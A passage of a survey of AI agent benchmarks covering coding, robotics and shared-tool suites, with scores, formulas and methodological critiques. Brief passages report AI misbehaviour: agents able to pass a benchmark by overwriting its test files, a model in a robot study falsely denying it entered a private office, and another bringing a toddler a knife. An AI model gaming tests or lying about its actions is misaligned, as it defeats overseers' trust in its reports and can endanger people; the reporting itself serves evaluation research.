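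Seven of ten is a count of benchmarks and does not measure how many tasks in each are faulty. Finding a shortcut also proves only that an agent could cheat. Agents could pass every task in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, by overwriting the test files, but that is no evidence that the agents on its leaderboard did so. The changes in SWE-bench's rankings are more damaging because they involve patches that real agents submitted and that passed the original tests.

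### Terminal-Bench and complete instructions

One way to avoid unfair hidden tests is to describe them in the instructions. In version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, the Laude Institute's benchmark of command-line work, one task asks for a faster replacement for the part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, that decides whether two networks have the same structure. The instructions name the NetworkX version whose answers the replacement must match, list the unusual inputs in the tests, and require it to be at least 5,000 times as fast as the original on average. The agent therefore knows in advance that even a correct program will fail if it misses the speed target.

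Newer versions are much harder. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives results for seven models on two of them. On version 2.1, all seven scored between 81.5% and 92.8%, and Cognition's SWE-2 came first. On version 4, scores ranged from 7.6% to 57.9%, and SWE-2 came fourth with 27.3%. GPT-6 Astra was 2.9 points behind SWE-2 on version 2.1 but 30.6 points ahead on version 4. Version 2.1 is saturated, meaning the best systems score too high for it to distinguish them.

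### Would the maintainer merge it?

Programmers rarely receive instructions as complete as the NetworkX task's. FrontierCode deliberately gives the agent less. Its instructions are about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's, though the agent also gets the project's guidelines on testing and style, as a human contributor would. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark with more than 20 maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, and each maintainer spent over 40 hours per task (*Introducing FrontierCode*).

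One task comes from jsonschema, a tool written in C++. The agent must create a function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning, so that warnings always go to standard error with the prefix "warning:". Each solution goes through several checks.

- Tests that the agent has not seen check how the program behaves. If a valid solution uses other names or error messages, a language model can adapt the tests to it, which would have saved a correct pylint patch with a differently named function.
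- The agent's own tests run on the old code, where they must fail. A test that passes before the repair cannot detect the fault.
- Ordinary commands build the program and run the project's style checks and existing tests.
- A scope check limits which files the agent may change and by how much.
- A language model reads the changes and grades their quality against written criteria.

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker, which would stop a merge if missed, or a non-blocker, such as a style preference. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria that it meets. If style criteria are the only non-blockers and carry 30% of the weight, a patch that clears every blocker and earns half of the style weight scores 85%. Because only patches that clear every blocker score above zero, the average score cannot exceed the share of such patches.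 A model that scores 45% has therefore produced mergeable patches at least 45% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed the LOG_WARNING task because of how it handled multi-line warnings. It used the new function for the first line and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker. Another maintainer might have merged the patch and asked for a tidier version later, so FrontierCode partly measures agreement with particular people about how much such risks matter.

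Each task's writer tests the criteria with a deliberately wrong solution, which should fail, and a valid solution unlike the reference one, which should pass. Lu and colleagues report a grading error rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, but they describe the figure in one place as covering only wrongly accepted solutions and in another as covering all errors.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released on October 27, 2026, draws on 55% more projects than version 1.1, has 43% more blockers, and has reference solutions that change 67% more files. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning requirements that the agent should infer from the code. If an issue reports a bug in one function and a neighbouring function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. The Django username rules would be a good example if the issue had mentioned only one of them. The table shows the scores at launch,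 with each model at its best reasoning effort setting.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost since 1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 22.7 | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 26.1 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 24.6 | 43.9% |
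| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 | 44.2% |

The gap between the first and last models grew from about 11 points to 28, so version 2.0 separates models much better. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, has since scored 49.1% at the second-highest effort setting, at a cost of $14.19 per task, according to Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2*. At the highest setting, it scored 45.7% and cost $44.70 per task. This 3.4-point difference is almost as large as the 3.6 points between Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' own implementation of FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks, according to its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page, and 3.6 points on a set of that size is fewer than five tasks.

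Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models cannot learn them in training. This protects FrontierCode from the contamination that spoiled SWE-bench Verified, but it also prevents outsiders from auditing the tasks as OpenAI audited SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info". Cognition also has a commercial interest, since it sells the coding agent Devin and trains SWE-2, but its own model fell from third to sixth among the eight in the new version. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models independently, provides some outside checking. It gives FrontierCode 2.0 a weight of 15% in its main index, and its implementation scores any run as zero if the agent gained forbidden access to the solution.

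### Separating the model from the harness

All these scores belong to a pair of model and harness. Ge and colleagues try to separate the two with item response theory, a method that the designers of school examinations use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In their version, the probability that model m in harness s solves task j is

P = σ(θ_m + θ_s − β_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

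Here θ_m is the model's ability, θ_s is the harness's ability and β_j is the task's difficulty. Suppose a model has an ability of 1.0 and its harness 0.5. On a task of difficulty 1.5, θ_m + θ_s − β_j is zero and the chance of success is 50%. A better harness with an ability of 1.0 raises the chance to 62%. On an easy task of difficulty −1.5, the same change raises it only from 95% to 97%. The same harness can thus make a large difference on hard tasks and almost none on easy ones.

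The split also makes it possible to combine leaderboards, which seldom include the same pair of model and harness but often share one or the other. Ge and colleagues combined the published results of SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, a benchmark in which agents make programs run faster. They also trained a second predictor to estimate a task's difficulty from its instructions, reference solution, tests and surrounding code. A benchmark designer could use it to judge a new task's difficulty without running any agents, which would save money because a single run through SWE-bench Verified costs between $350 and $500.

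They tested the method by withholding some results and predicting them from the rest. On all four benchmarks, it predicted results on unseen tasks significantly better than assuming each agent would succeed at its average rate.

Only differences between models, or between harnesses, are meaningful, because adding 1 to every model's ability and subtracting 1 from every harness's would leave all the predictions unchanged. The two abilities therefore don't show what percentage of a score is due to the model. The formula also assumes that the better of two harnesses is better for every model, but in Liu and Han's comparison the better harness depended on the model. SWE-bench Pro and GSO ran every model in one fixed harness, so the estimated differences between harnesses come from the other two benchmarks.

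A harness can also change an agent's reliability without changing its average success rate. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) gave three models six sets of tools with nearly the same capabilities and compared 11,700 attempts at repairing code. Each model's average success rate was similar with every set. But the weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, had a pass^9 of 9.4% with separate tools for searching, viewing and editing files, compared with 2.0% with only a command line. With the separate tools, its successes were concentrated on fewer tasks, a difference that a single ability score per harness does not capture.

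### What a merged patch leaves out

Even a FrontierCode task begins after the main decisions are made. Before anyone wrote the LOG_WARNING instructions, somebody had decided that warnings should appear even for users who had not asked for detailed output. That choice affects everyone whose programs read the tool's output, and some of them might have objected. OpenAI makes a related point about open-source projects, where issues and patches often result from long discussions between maintainers and contributors. Benchmark builders start from the outcome of these discussions, and the agent works alone in a sealed copy of the project.

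Work also continues after the merge, when somebody has to release the new version, watch for errors and reverse the change if it causes trouble. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks in which such trouble would be expensive, because they come from private business software and involve billing, taxes and moving customers between systems. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had the highest success rate, 38.8%, but that figure is imprecise because there were only ten tasks. The tasks still require only code changes, not a safe release.

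A good reply to this criticism is that code is a general means to other work. An agent that can write and run programs can convert files, reconcile accounts, query databases and send messages. It can also do much of the work of releasing software, which consists largely of running commands. If so, the concentration of benchmarks in programming matters less than it seems. Xu, Saghir and their colleagues provide some support. In one of their setups, agents could only run Python, so they searched, edited and tested entirely through short programs. They solved about as many tasks as agents with a command line, and in the best case used 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens. These were all programming tasks, but coding harnesses also do well on CocoaBench, which combines vision, search and code.

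The reply is convincing about carrying out work but much weaker about deciding and agreeing on what to do. An agent with a command line could write a script that moves every customer to a new billing system within minutes. But the sales team may have promised some customers their old prices, and if nobody recorded the promise in the code or the database, the agent would have to know to ask about it, and whom to ask.

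## Embodied interaction: from ALFWorld to the Embodied Agent Arena and RoboDojo

Unlike command-line work, physical work requires an agent to see where things are and control a body that moves among them. ALFWorld (2020), an early household benchmark that researchers later used to test language models, left out both requirements.

ALFWorld takes chores from ALFRED, a set of tasks in a simulated 3D house, and turns them into a text game. To put a heated apple on a table, the agent types commands such as "go to countertop 1", "take apple 1 from countertop 1" and "heat apple 1 with microwave 1". After each command, it receives a sentence listing what is in front of it. The agent has to guess where an apple might be and do things in a sensible order, but the environment recognises the objects, finds the path and closes the gripper. Scores on this text version therefore measure planning, and a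 real robot could follow the same commands only if other software handled perception and movement. AgentBench, a 2023 suite for language agents, uses ALFWorld as its household test.

### Who does the seeing and moving

In LIBERO (2023), a simulated robot arm carries out tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. Researchers built it for robot policies, neural networks that learn from demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Diao, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted it for general-purpose agents in *LIBERO-Agent*. They argue that a benchmark that preselects the camera images or offers ready-made commands does part of what the agent is being tested on, so its score no longer shows what the agent contributed.

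Their interface has only three tools, which start an episode, carry out a sequence of up to 50 small movements, and end the episode. Seven numbers describe each movement: three for position (at most 5 cm along each axis), three for rotation and one for the gripper. The agent chooses which images and measurements to inspect and processes them with its own programs.

The main test has 30 tasks, ten each for perception, short manipulation and long sequences. An agent gets full credit on a perception or short manipulation task only if it succeeds in all three runs (pass^3). The perception tasks need only an easy movement once the agent has found the right object. In one, the agent has to lift three identical-looking mugs to tell which is heaviest.

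Four of the seven agents reliably identified the right object on nine of the ten perception tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max completed only three of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 completed one each, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed none. GPT-6 Astra completed all ten, as well as all five easy short tasks, such as opening a drawer, and two of the five hard ones, such as wiping up a spill. The other six agents completed none of the hard ones.

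The result also depends on what the agent can sense. On the ten short tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed three with colour images and the arm's position, five when it also received forces and speeds, and seven when it also received measured distances and the cameras' calibration. Claude Opus 5 went from one to three and Claude Fable 5.1 from none to two. Each gain is only one or two tasks, so its size is uncertain.

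On the long tasks, just over half of the stages that GPT-6 Astra reached and failed involved interference between stages, such as when an object it had put down blocked a later movement. A test of single movements would not have exposed this problem.

### The Embodied Agent Arena

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of embodied abilities. Its Embodied Agent Arena has 1,000 cases from 32 existing sources and a new set of 168 measurement problems. The researchers tested ten models that accept images as well as text.

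In three of the five domains, the agent answers questions about images. Geometry cases concern quantities such as how far the camera moved, spatial reasoning cases concern relations such as which object is nearer, and affordance cases concern where to touch an object, such as a pair of scissors, in order to use it. In the other two domains, task planning and manipulation, the agent acts in an environment. The rule for success is

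Success(s, g) = 1 if g₁(s), g₂(s), …, g_K(s) all hold, and 0 otherwise

where s is the state of the environment at the end and g₁ to g_K are the conditions that make up the goal. In one ALFRED task, the agent had to clean a bar of soap and leave it in the bath. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned the soap but placed it on an object named Bathtub instead of one named BathtubBasin, and finished with one of three conditions met. Gemini 3.8 Flash did the same, then picked up the soap, moved it to the basin and succeeded.

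| Model | Spatial reasoning | Task planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Claude Fable | 62.0% | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.4% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| OpenAI's Sol | 60.7% | 44.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9% | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51.6% | 31.2% | 20.9% |
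| Qwen-397B | 50.6% | 19.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen-27B | 48.0% | 19.1% | 11.0% |

Qwen-Max nearly matches GPT-6 Astra on spatial reasoning, but it completes less than half as many planning tasks and less than a quarter as many manipulation tasks. Spatial reasoning scores separate the weakest models from the rest, but they are a poor guide to which of the stronger models can finish a task. The correlation between spatial and planning scores is 0.80 across all ten models but only 0.34 among the seven closed-weight models.

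Vision is only one of the difficulties in the planning domain. Of its 157 tasks, 94 come from ScienceWorld and VirtualHome, which present their worlds as text or symbols. Claude Fable completed 79 of these and Gemini 4 Argon 72. On the other 63, which include household tasks that depend on images, Fable completed only 21 and Gemini 4 Argon 38. A model that plans well in text may therefore plan poorly from images. The 40 tasks from ALFRED and ALFWorld are also hard for some models. Gemini 4 Argon completed 30 and GPT-6 Astra 29, but the three models with downloadable weights completed between four and eight each.

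None of the ten models completed any of the eight planning tasks in which the agent has to make a simulated body sit down. Gemini 4 Argon came within 20 cm of the seat and issued the sit action in seven of these tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so in five. On one couch, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash issued the action, said they were seated and stopped, but the verifier recorded a failure for both. The verifier does not report which posture or contact condition was missing. The failures alone cannot rule out a faulty verifier, which would also fail every model every time, as some of the coding tests that OpenAI audited did. Of the tokens GPT-6 Astra spent on failed planning attempts, 63.7% went to the sitting tasks, partly because their budgets were much larger than those of most other tasks.

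The manipulation domain includes CALVIN, in which the agent has to reach five goals in a row with a robot arm. Five of the models reached the first goal in seven or eight of their ten attempts. GPT-6 Astra reached the third goal in seven attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in four each, Sol in one and Claude Fable in none. The agents control the arm by writing programs, and 65 of the 100 attempts contained a program that crashed. The agents later got code to run in 62 of those 65 attempts, but reached all five goals in only three.

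The manipulation ranking also depends on how tasks are weighted. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Gemini 4 Argon by 47.8% to 44.0% when every task counts equally, but trails it by 44.5% to 47.4% when each of the 13 sources counts equally. The groups of runs in this domain also had different budgets, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence for ranking one model above another.

### One scale for 44 robot policies

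Results from different robot benchmarks are hard to compare because few policies have run on all of them. Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* with a method used for school exams. If some pupils sit two exams, their results show how much harder one is than the other, and examiners can then compare pupils who sat only one. They used this method to link the simulated benchmarks LIBERO, SimplerEnv, RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo. They collected 395,092 trials by 44 policies, 25 of which had run on at least two of the benchmarks.

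Their formula resembles the one that Ge and colleagues used to separate models from harnesses. For a policy with general capability μ and a task of difficulty β, the expected score P satisfies

ln(P / (1 − P)) = (μ + γ − β) / 173.7

where γ is an adjustment for how well the policy suits that kind of benchmark. The constant puts the ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players use. A policy rated 400 points above a task's difficulty has an expected score of 91%. Failed attempts earn partial credit where a benchmark records progress.

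To test the scale, Yang and colleagues hid all of a policy's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its results on the others. The predicted average was off by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 11.9 when they used the other policies' average. The method worked well between RoboDojo and RoboTwin 2.0, which both use two robot arms. LIBERO uses one arm, and its results alone predicted RoboTwin 2.0 results less accurately than the other policies' average did. Even within robot manipulation, a high score on one benchmark can poorly predict performance on another. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds on 97% of LIBERO trials but ranks 38th of 44 in general capability.

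Yang and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the best policy's expected score is at least 50% on 90% of its tasks. By this rule, every benchmark they compare is saturated except RoboDojo, where the best policy, WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, has an expected score of at least 50% on 44% of tasks. Any given policy's odds of success on the median RoboDojo task are about 1/1,200 of its odds on the median LIBERO task.

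GPT-6 Astra ranks sixth of the 44 policies, although it had no robot training. Its exact place is uncertain because the 95% interval for its rating includes the ratings of the policies in third to tenth place. GPT-5.5, released five months earlier and tested in the same harness, ranks 39th. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65% on RoboDojo, compared with 42% for WALL-OSS-1.0-lite. Yang and colleagues left Fable 5.2 out of the ranking because fitting the ratings requires results for each task, which Anthropic had not published. They project that robot policies will saturate RoboDojo around September 2027, but Fable 5.2's lead suggests this could happen sooner.

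### What language models can and cannot do with an arm

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and 18 tasks on real robots. The simulated tasks fall under generalization (new rooms, lighting and clutter), memory, precision, long sequences, and open instructions. In one memory task, the robot has to remember an object that has disappeared on a conveyor belt and pick out a matching one later.

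In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra 50 times on each of the 42 tasks. The model receives the arms' positions and images from three cameras, then chooses where each hand should go next. Ordinary software converts these targets into joint movements, but the model has no ready-made commands for picking or placing. The table compares GPT-6 Astra's success rates with those of two leading robot policies in September 2026, when it ranked first among 43 systems.

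| System | Average | Generalization | Memory | Open instructions | Precision | Long sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5% | 30.5% | 38.7% | 31.0% | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| DM0.5 | 19.3% | 11.0% | 47.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% | 19.5% |
| G0.5 | 14.9% | 12.8% | 7.3% | 1.6% | 20.4% | 32.3% |

GPT-6 Astra does best when the hard part is understanding what to do. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at the solve_equation task, where no robot policy succeeded. In a task based on mahjong, it picked out the right tile in at least one attempt but never completed the task, while G0.5 succeeded 90% of the time. It failed every attempt to insert tubes into a rack and succeeded in 2% of attempts to build a tower. In one failed attempt, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next.

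A single rating does not show this unevenness. RoboDojo's task of pouring balls into a vase has a difficulty of 2078 and GPT-6 Astra has a rating of 1953, so without the adjustment γ the formula gives an expected score of about 33%, but Zhang and colleagues recorded full success in 4% of attempts. Partial credit may explain some of the difference, but Yang and colleagues find the same pattern across the three language models in their data. The models score 12 points above the scale's prediction on open instructions, 7 points below it on precision and 9 points below on long sequences.

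An important flaw in the comparison is that the language models received text from RoboDojo's wiki describing each task and its scoring stages, and the robot policies did not. This may have helped most on the tasks that depend on understanding the goal, where GPT-6 Astra has its largest lead. But the text cannot have been enough by itself, because GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's Flash model also received it and averaged 0.9% and 1.9%.

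The weakness in precision may also be shrinking quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) gives results from an index kept by Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models. The odds that the leading system completes a precision task rose 21-fold in three months, enough to turn a 4% chance into about 47%. Language models now hold the index's first two places, though most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

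### Experiments that the agent has to design

Most robot benchmarks specify what the scene should look like at the end. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a laboratory in which the agent has to find something out. In each of its 35 experiments in mechanics, electricity, optics, thermal physics and chemistry, the agent receives a goal but no procedure. In one, it has to measure the strength of gravity with a pendulum. Gravity varies between versions of the task, so remembering the usual 9.8 metres per second squared doesn't help.

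The agent swings the pendulum with a robot arm, reads the timer through a camera and decides how many readings it needs. It then submits a value with the readings that support it. The agent succeeds only if the value is close enough to the truth, the instruments produced the cited readings, and it has put the bench back in order.

With direct control of the arm, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 41.4% of the tasks, the best of seven agents, and four agents succeeded on fewer than 9%. Giving the agents true distances and software that plans collision-free movements changed their success rates by at most ten percentage points. Gao and colleagues then carried out every physical operation for three agents on five tasks, and the agents' success rates rose from at most 20% to at least 70%. Describing the method to the agents did not raise their success rates. On these five tasks, the agents could mostly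 design the experiment but could not physically perform it.

The strongest agents, by contrast, had already taken enough readings in about half of their failed runs, but then reported a value outside the tolerance or left the experiment incomplete. Agents also gave up too early on the five tasks that ask for the best possible result, such as a bridge that carries the greatest load. In 80% of those runs, they tested at most one design. An agent therefore has to judge when its evidence is good enough, as well as move an arm well.

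### How separate the ability still is

Now that general models control robots, a robotics score also reflects other abilities, such as tool use and coding. In LIBERO-Agent, the agent controls the robot by calling tools through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to software. In the Embodied Agent Arena, 95 of Qwen-Max's 200 rounds on CALVIN contained a syntax error, so part of its low manipulation score came from bad code.

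A model can also help write a robot's control program instead of controlling the robot continuously. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes programs that researchers developed with Claude Opus 5.5 for a real two-armed robot. The programs succeeded in 92.1% of trials across eight tasks, with no model running. Anthropic has tested its models with several kinds of control, from setting the force of each motor to giving high-level instructions to a separate robot policy. Embodied Skill Bench also varies how much control and help the agent receives. The same model may perform poorly with one kind of control and well with another.

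Newer benchmarks deliberately combine abilities. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. The model practises each task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then works in ten new scenes. The model's score depends on what it learned and recorded as well as how it moves.

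In *Embodied Playground*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 410 environments that include locks, cube puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi. In the Tower of Hanoi, the agent moves rings between pegs without putting a larger ring on a smaller one, and the longest versions need at least 31 moves. Like the Embodied Agent Arena's success rule, their verifier checks the final state, but it also checks whether the agent followed the rules throughout.

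These tests still begin with a working robot and a stated goal. In August 2025, Ilie, Freeman and Troy of Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could complete a set of robot dog tasks on its own. It got stuck connecting to the robot, a step that simulated benchmarks normally handle for the agent. EmbodiedLab leaves somewhat more to the agent, because each bench holds more instruments than any one method needs. But nobody else works in the laboratory, so the agent never has to ask whether it may use an instrument.

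A robot in a home or office also has to behave well around people. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with control of a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in the written version. When controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs although it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates do not predict how often they would occur in a real home. They attribute many of the failures to models misunderstanding their surroundings, a problem the written version avoids by describing the scene.

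## General AgentBench: the same tasks with one shared set of tools

Because single benchmarks are narrow, several research groups have combined many of them into one suite. In *AgentBench*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested 27 language models in eight environments: an operating system, a database, a network of linked facts, a card game, lateral thinking puzzles, the household tasks of ALFWorld, an online shop and general web browsing. Each environment runs separately, with its own tasks, actions and scoring, so an agent working in the database never uses the online shop.

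### What an average over a suite says

The eight AgentBench scores measure different things. In the database, the score is the share of tasks completed. In the puzzles, it is the share of a hidden story that the agent guesses, and in web browsing it is the share of steps that the agent gets right. The environments also differ in difficulty. The 27 models averaged 30.7 points in the shop and 3.5 on the puzzles, so a plain average would mostly reflect the shop. Liu and colleagues therefore rescale each score before averaging:

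overall score = (1/8) × Σ (s_e / m_e)

Here s_e is the model's score in environment e and m_e is the average score of all 27 models there. One point on the puzzles counts almost nine times as much as one point in the shop.

Rescaling stops one environment from dominating the overall score, but that score still can't show where a model fails. Claude 2 came second overall with 2.49 despite scoring zero on web browsing, while the older Claude 1.3 came third with 2.44 and scored 25.0 on browsing. Someone choosing between the two for browsing by overall score would have picked the worse one. *OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also found that frontier models specialise in different domains.

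This kind of average describes how well a model would serve someone who splits their work among the environments in the same proportions and starts the agent in the right one each time. It doesn't measure performance on a task that begins in the database and ends in the shop.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They point out that accuracy treats very different failures as equal. For example, an agent scores zero on a web benchmark whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card details.

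Kapoor and colleagues also compared harnesses made for one benchmark with a general harness that works on several. The specialised harness was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general harness was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons. Using a general harness evidently lowers accuracy, but the harnesses differ in their prompts, tools and control logic, so the comparison does not identify the cause.

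### One list of 301 tools

In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of the tools. Their General AgentBench has 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks.

| Domain | Benchmark | Tasks | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | BrowseComp | 124 | Find an obscure fact through many web searches |
| Search | WebVoyager | 65 | Complete an everyday errand on the web |
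| Coding | SWE-bench Verified | 50 | Repair a reported bug |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench | 80 | Reach a required result from the command line |
| Reasoning | MathHay | 75 | Calculate from facts scattered through long documents |
| Tool use | τ²-bench | 50 | Serve a customer under a company's policy |
| Tool use | MCP-Bench | 52 | Combine real tools from several services |

Ten models from 2025 attempted each task three times in each of two conditions. In the first, the agent had only the tools from the task's own benchmark, as in ordinary testing. In the second, it had the tools from all the benchmarks at once, and the task had no label such as "search" or "coding".

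The shared list comes from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools in a standard format. Each benchmark's environment runs behind one or more of these servers. A central program called the Host connects to every server, collects its tools and records which server each tool belongs to. The model receives a single list of 301 tools from 35 servers, including 14 tools for an airline, 34 for biomedical research, 21 for NASA data and 16 for converting units. When the model calls airline_book_reservation, the Host looks up the name, forwards the call to the airline server and returns the result in a common format.

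All the servers stay available throughout, so calls to irrelevant tools still succeed. For example, an agent with a search task can run code and get valid output that doesn't help with the search.

The agent still gets clues about the kind of task it faces. Bug reports are easy to recognise, tool names such as airline_book_reservation indicate what the tools do, and the prompts for some tasks include a policy document for the domain. The added difficulty therefore probably lies more in choosing among the tools than in recognising the type of task.

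### What the ten models lost

Scores fell in 60 of the 70 combinations of model and benchmark, rose in seven and stayed the same in three. Li and colleagues report average relative drops ranging from 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too high, because it compares two kinds of average. For eight of the ten models, both averages pool the tasks within each domain and then give the four domains equal weight. For the two Claude models, the average with separate tools is a plain mean of the seven benchmarks. With the first method for both averages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 goes from 45.1% to 45.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's drop is 15.2% instead of 16.3%. The table uses these corrected averages. Each cell gives the score with separate tools, then the score with all tools.

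| Model | Average | Relative drop | MathHay | τ²-bench | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.9% → 47.1% | 22.7% | 64.0% → 64.0% | 60.0% → 32.0% | 76.4% → 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.1% → 39.1% | 15.2% | 54.7% → 34.7% | 46.0% → 44.0% | 40.0% → 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.1% → 45.0% | under 1% | 32.0% → 36.0% | 49.0% → 48.0% | 45.0% → 56.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.4% → 32.4% | 27.2% | 61.3% → 24.0% | 50.0% → 46.0% | 49.0% → 46.2% |
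| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% → 30.5% | 31.2% | 60.0% → 36.0% | 50.0% → 38.3% | 42.3% → 32.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.5% → 30.9% | 25.5% | 45.3% → 32.0% | 50.0% → 38.3% | 40.2% → 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9% → 37.0% | 9.5% | 34.7% → 33.3% | 55.0% → 54.0% | 58.6% → 46.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36.6% → 26.1% | 28.7% | 46.7% → 38.7% | 63.0% → 26.0% | 35.9% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3-Next | 36.4% → 32.6% | 10.4% | 44.0% → 42.0% | 50.0% → 48.9% | 25.8% → 35.4% |
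| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.9% → 29.7% | 9.8% | 47.3% → 46.7% | 20.0% → 17.1% | 29.2% → 43.1% |

GPT-5 led the next model by almost 15 points with separate tools but by about two points with shared tools. Both Gemini models scored higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 with separate tools and lower with shared tools. A model's score with separate tools therefore poorly predicted how much its score would drop with shared tools.

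With the shared set of tools, the loss on each benchmark varied by model. GPT-5 lost almost half its score on τ²-bench and nothing on MathHay. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost little on τ²-bench, but its MathHay score fell from 61.3% to 24.0%. MathHay supplies no tools of its own because its documents contain every fact needed, so a model that does well on it with the shared list has to answer without using any of the 301 tools.

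Even first place depends on how the scores are averaged. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 47.1% to 45.0% when the four domains count equally, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads by 48.0% to 45.9% when the seven benchmarks count equally. Li and colleagues name Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the strongest model overall.

### Why some search scores rose

Six of the seven gains were on search tasks. DeepSeek-R1's WebVoyager score rose by almost half, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 16.2% to 23.1% on BrowseComp. Li and colleagues examined the runs and found that these agents were using tools meant for other benchmarks, mostly from the MCP-Bench servers.

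In one case, the agent had to find an AI model and details about it. With only web search, it reworded its queries over six turns and ended with a superficial description. With the shared set of tools, it found one that searches the catalogue of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It filtered the catalogue and then fetched the model's full record.

A benchmark that restricts an agent's tools can thus make a job harder than it would be in practice. The gains also make the drops harder to interpret, because each score with shared tools reflects both the harm from distracting tools and the help from useful ones. On search tasks, distraction may have lowered scores by more than the published drops.

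### What may have caused the drop

The simplest explanation is that agents pick the wrong tools from a long list, but the extra text the model has to read may also lower scores by itself. Li and colleagues tested the effect of the extra text with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the tool-use tasks. They cut every tool description to one line, then removed the descriptions, then deleted tools that no correct run had used. The list shrank from 42,000 tokens to 24,000, but the score rose only from 34.8% to 35.5%.

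The length of the list therefore seems to matter little within that range. But the last step also removed many useless tools without restoring the score, which weakens the case that useless tools cause the drop. The test is limited because the shortened list still mixed tools from different benchmarks. Scores near 35% are also well below the roughly 53% that the main results imply for this model on tool use, so the set-ups must have differed.

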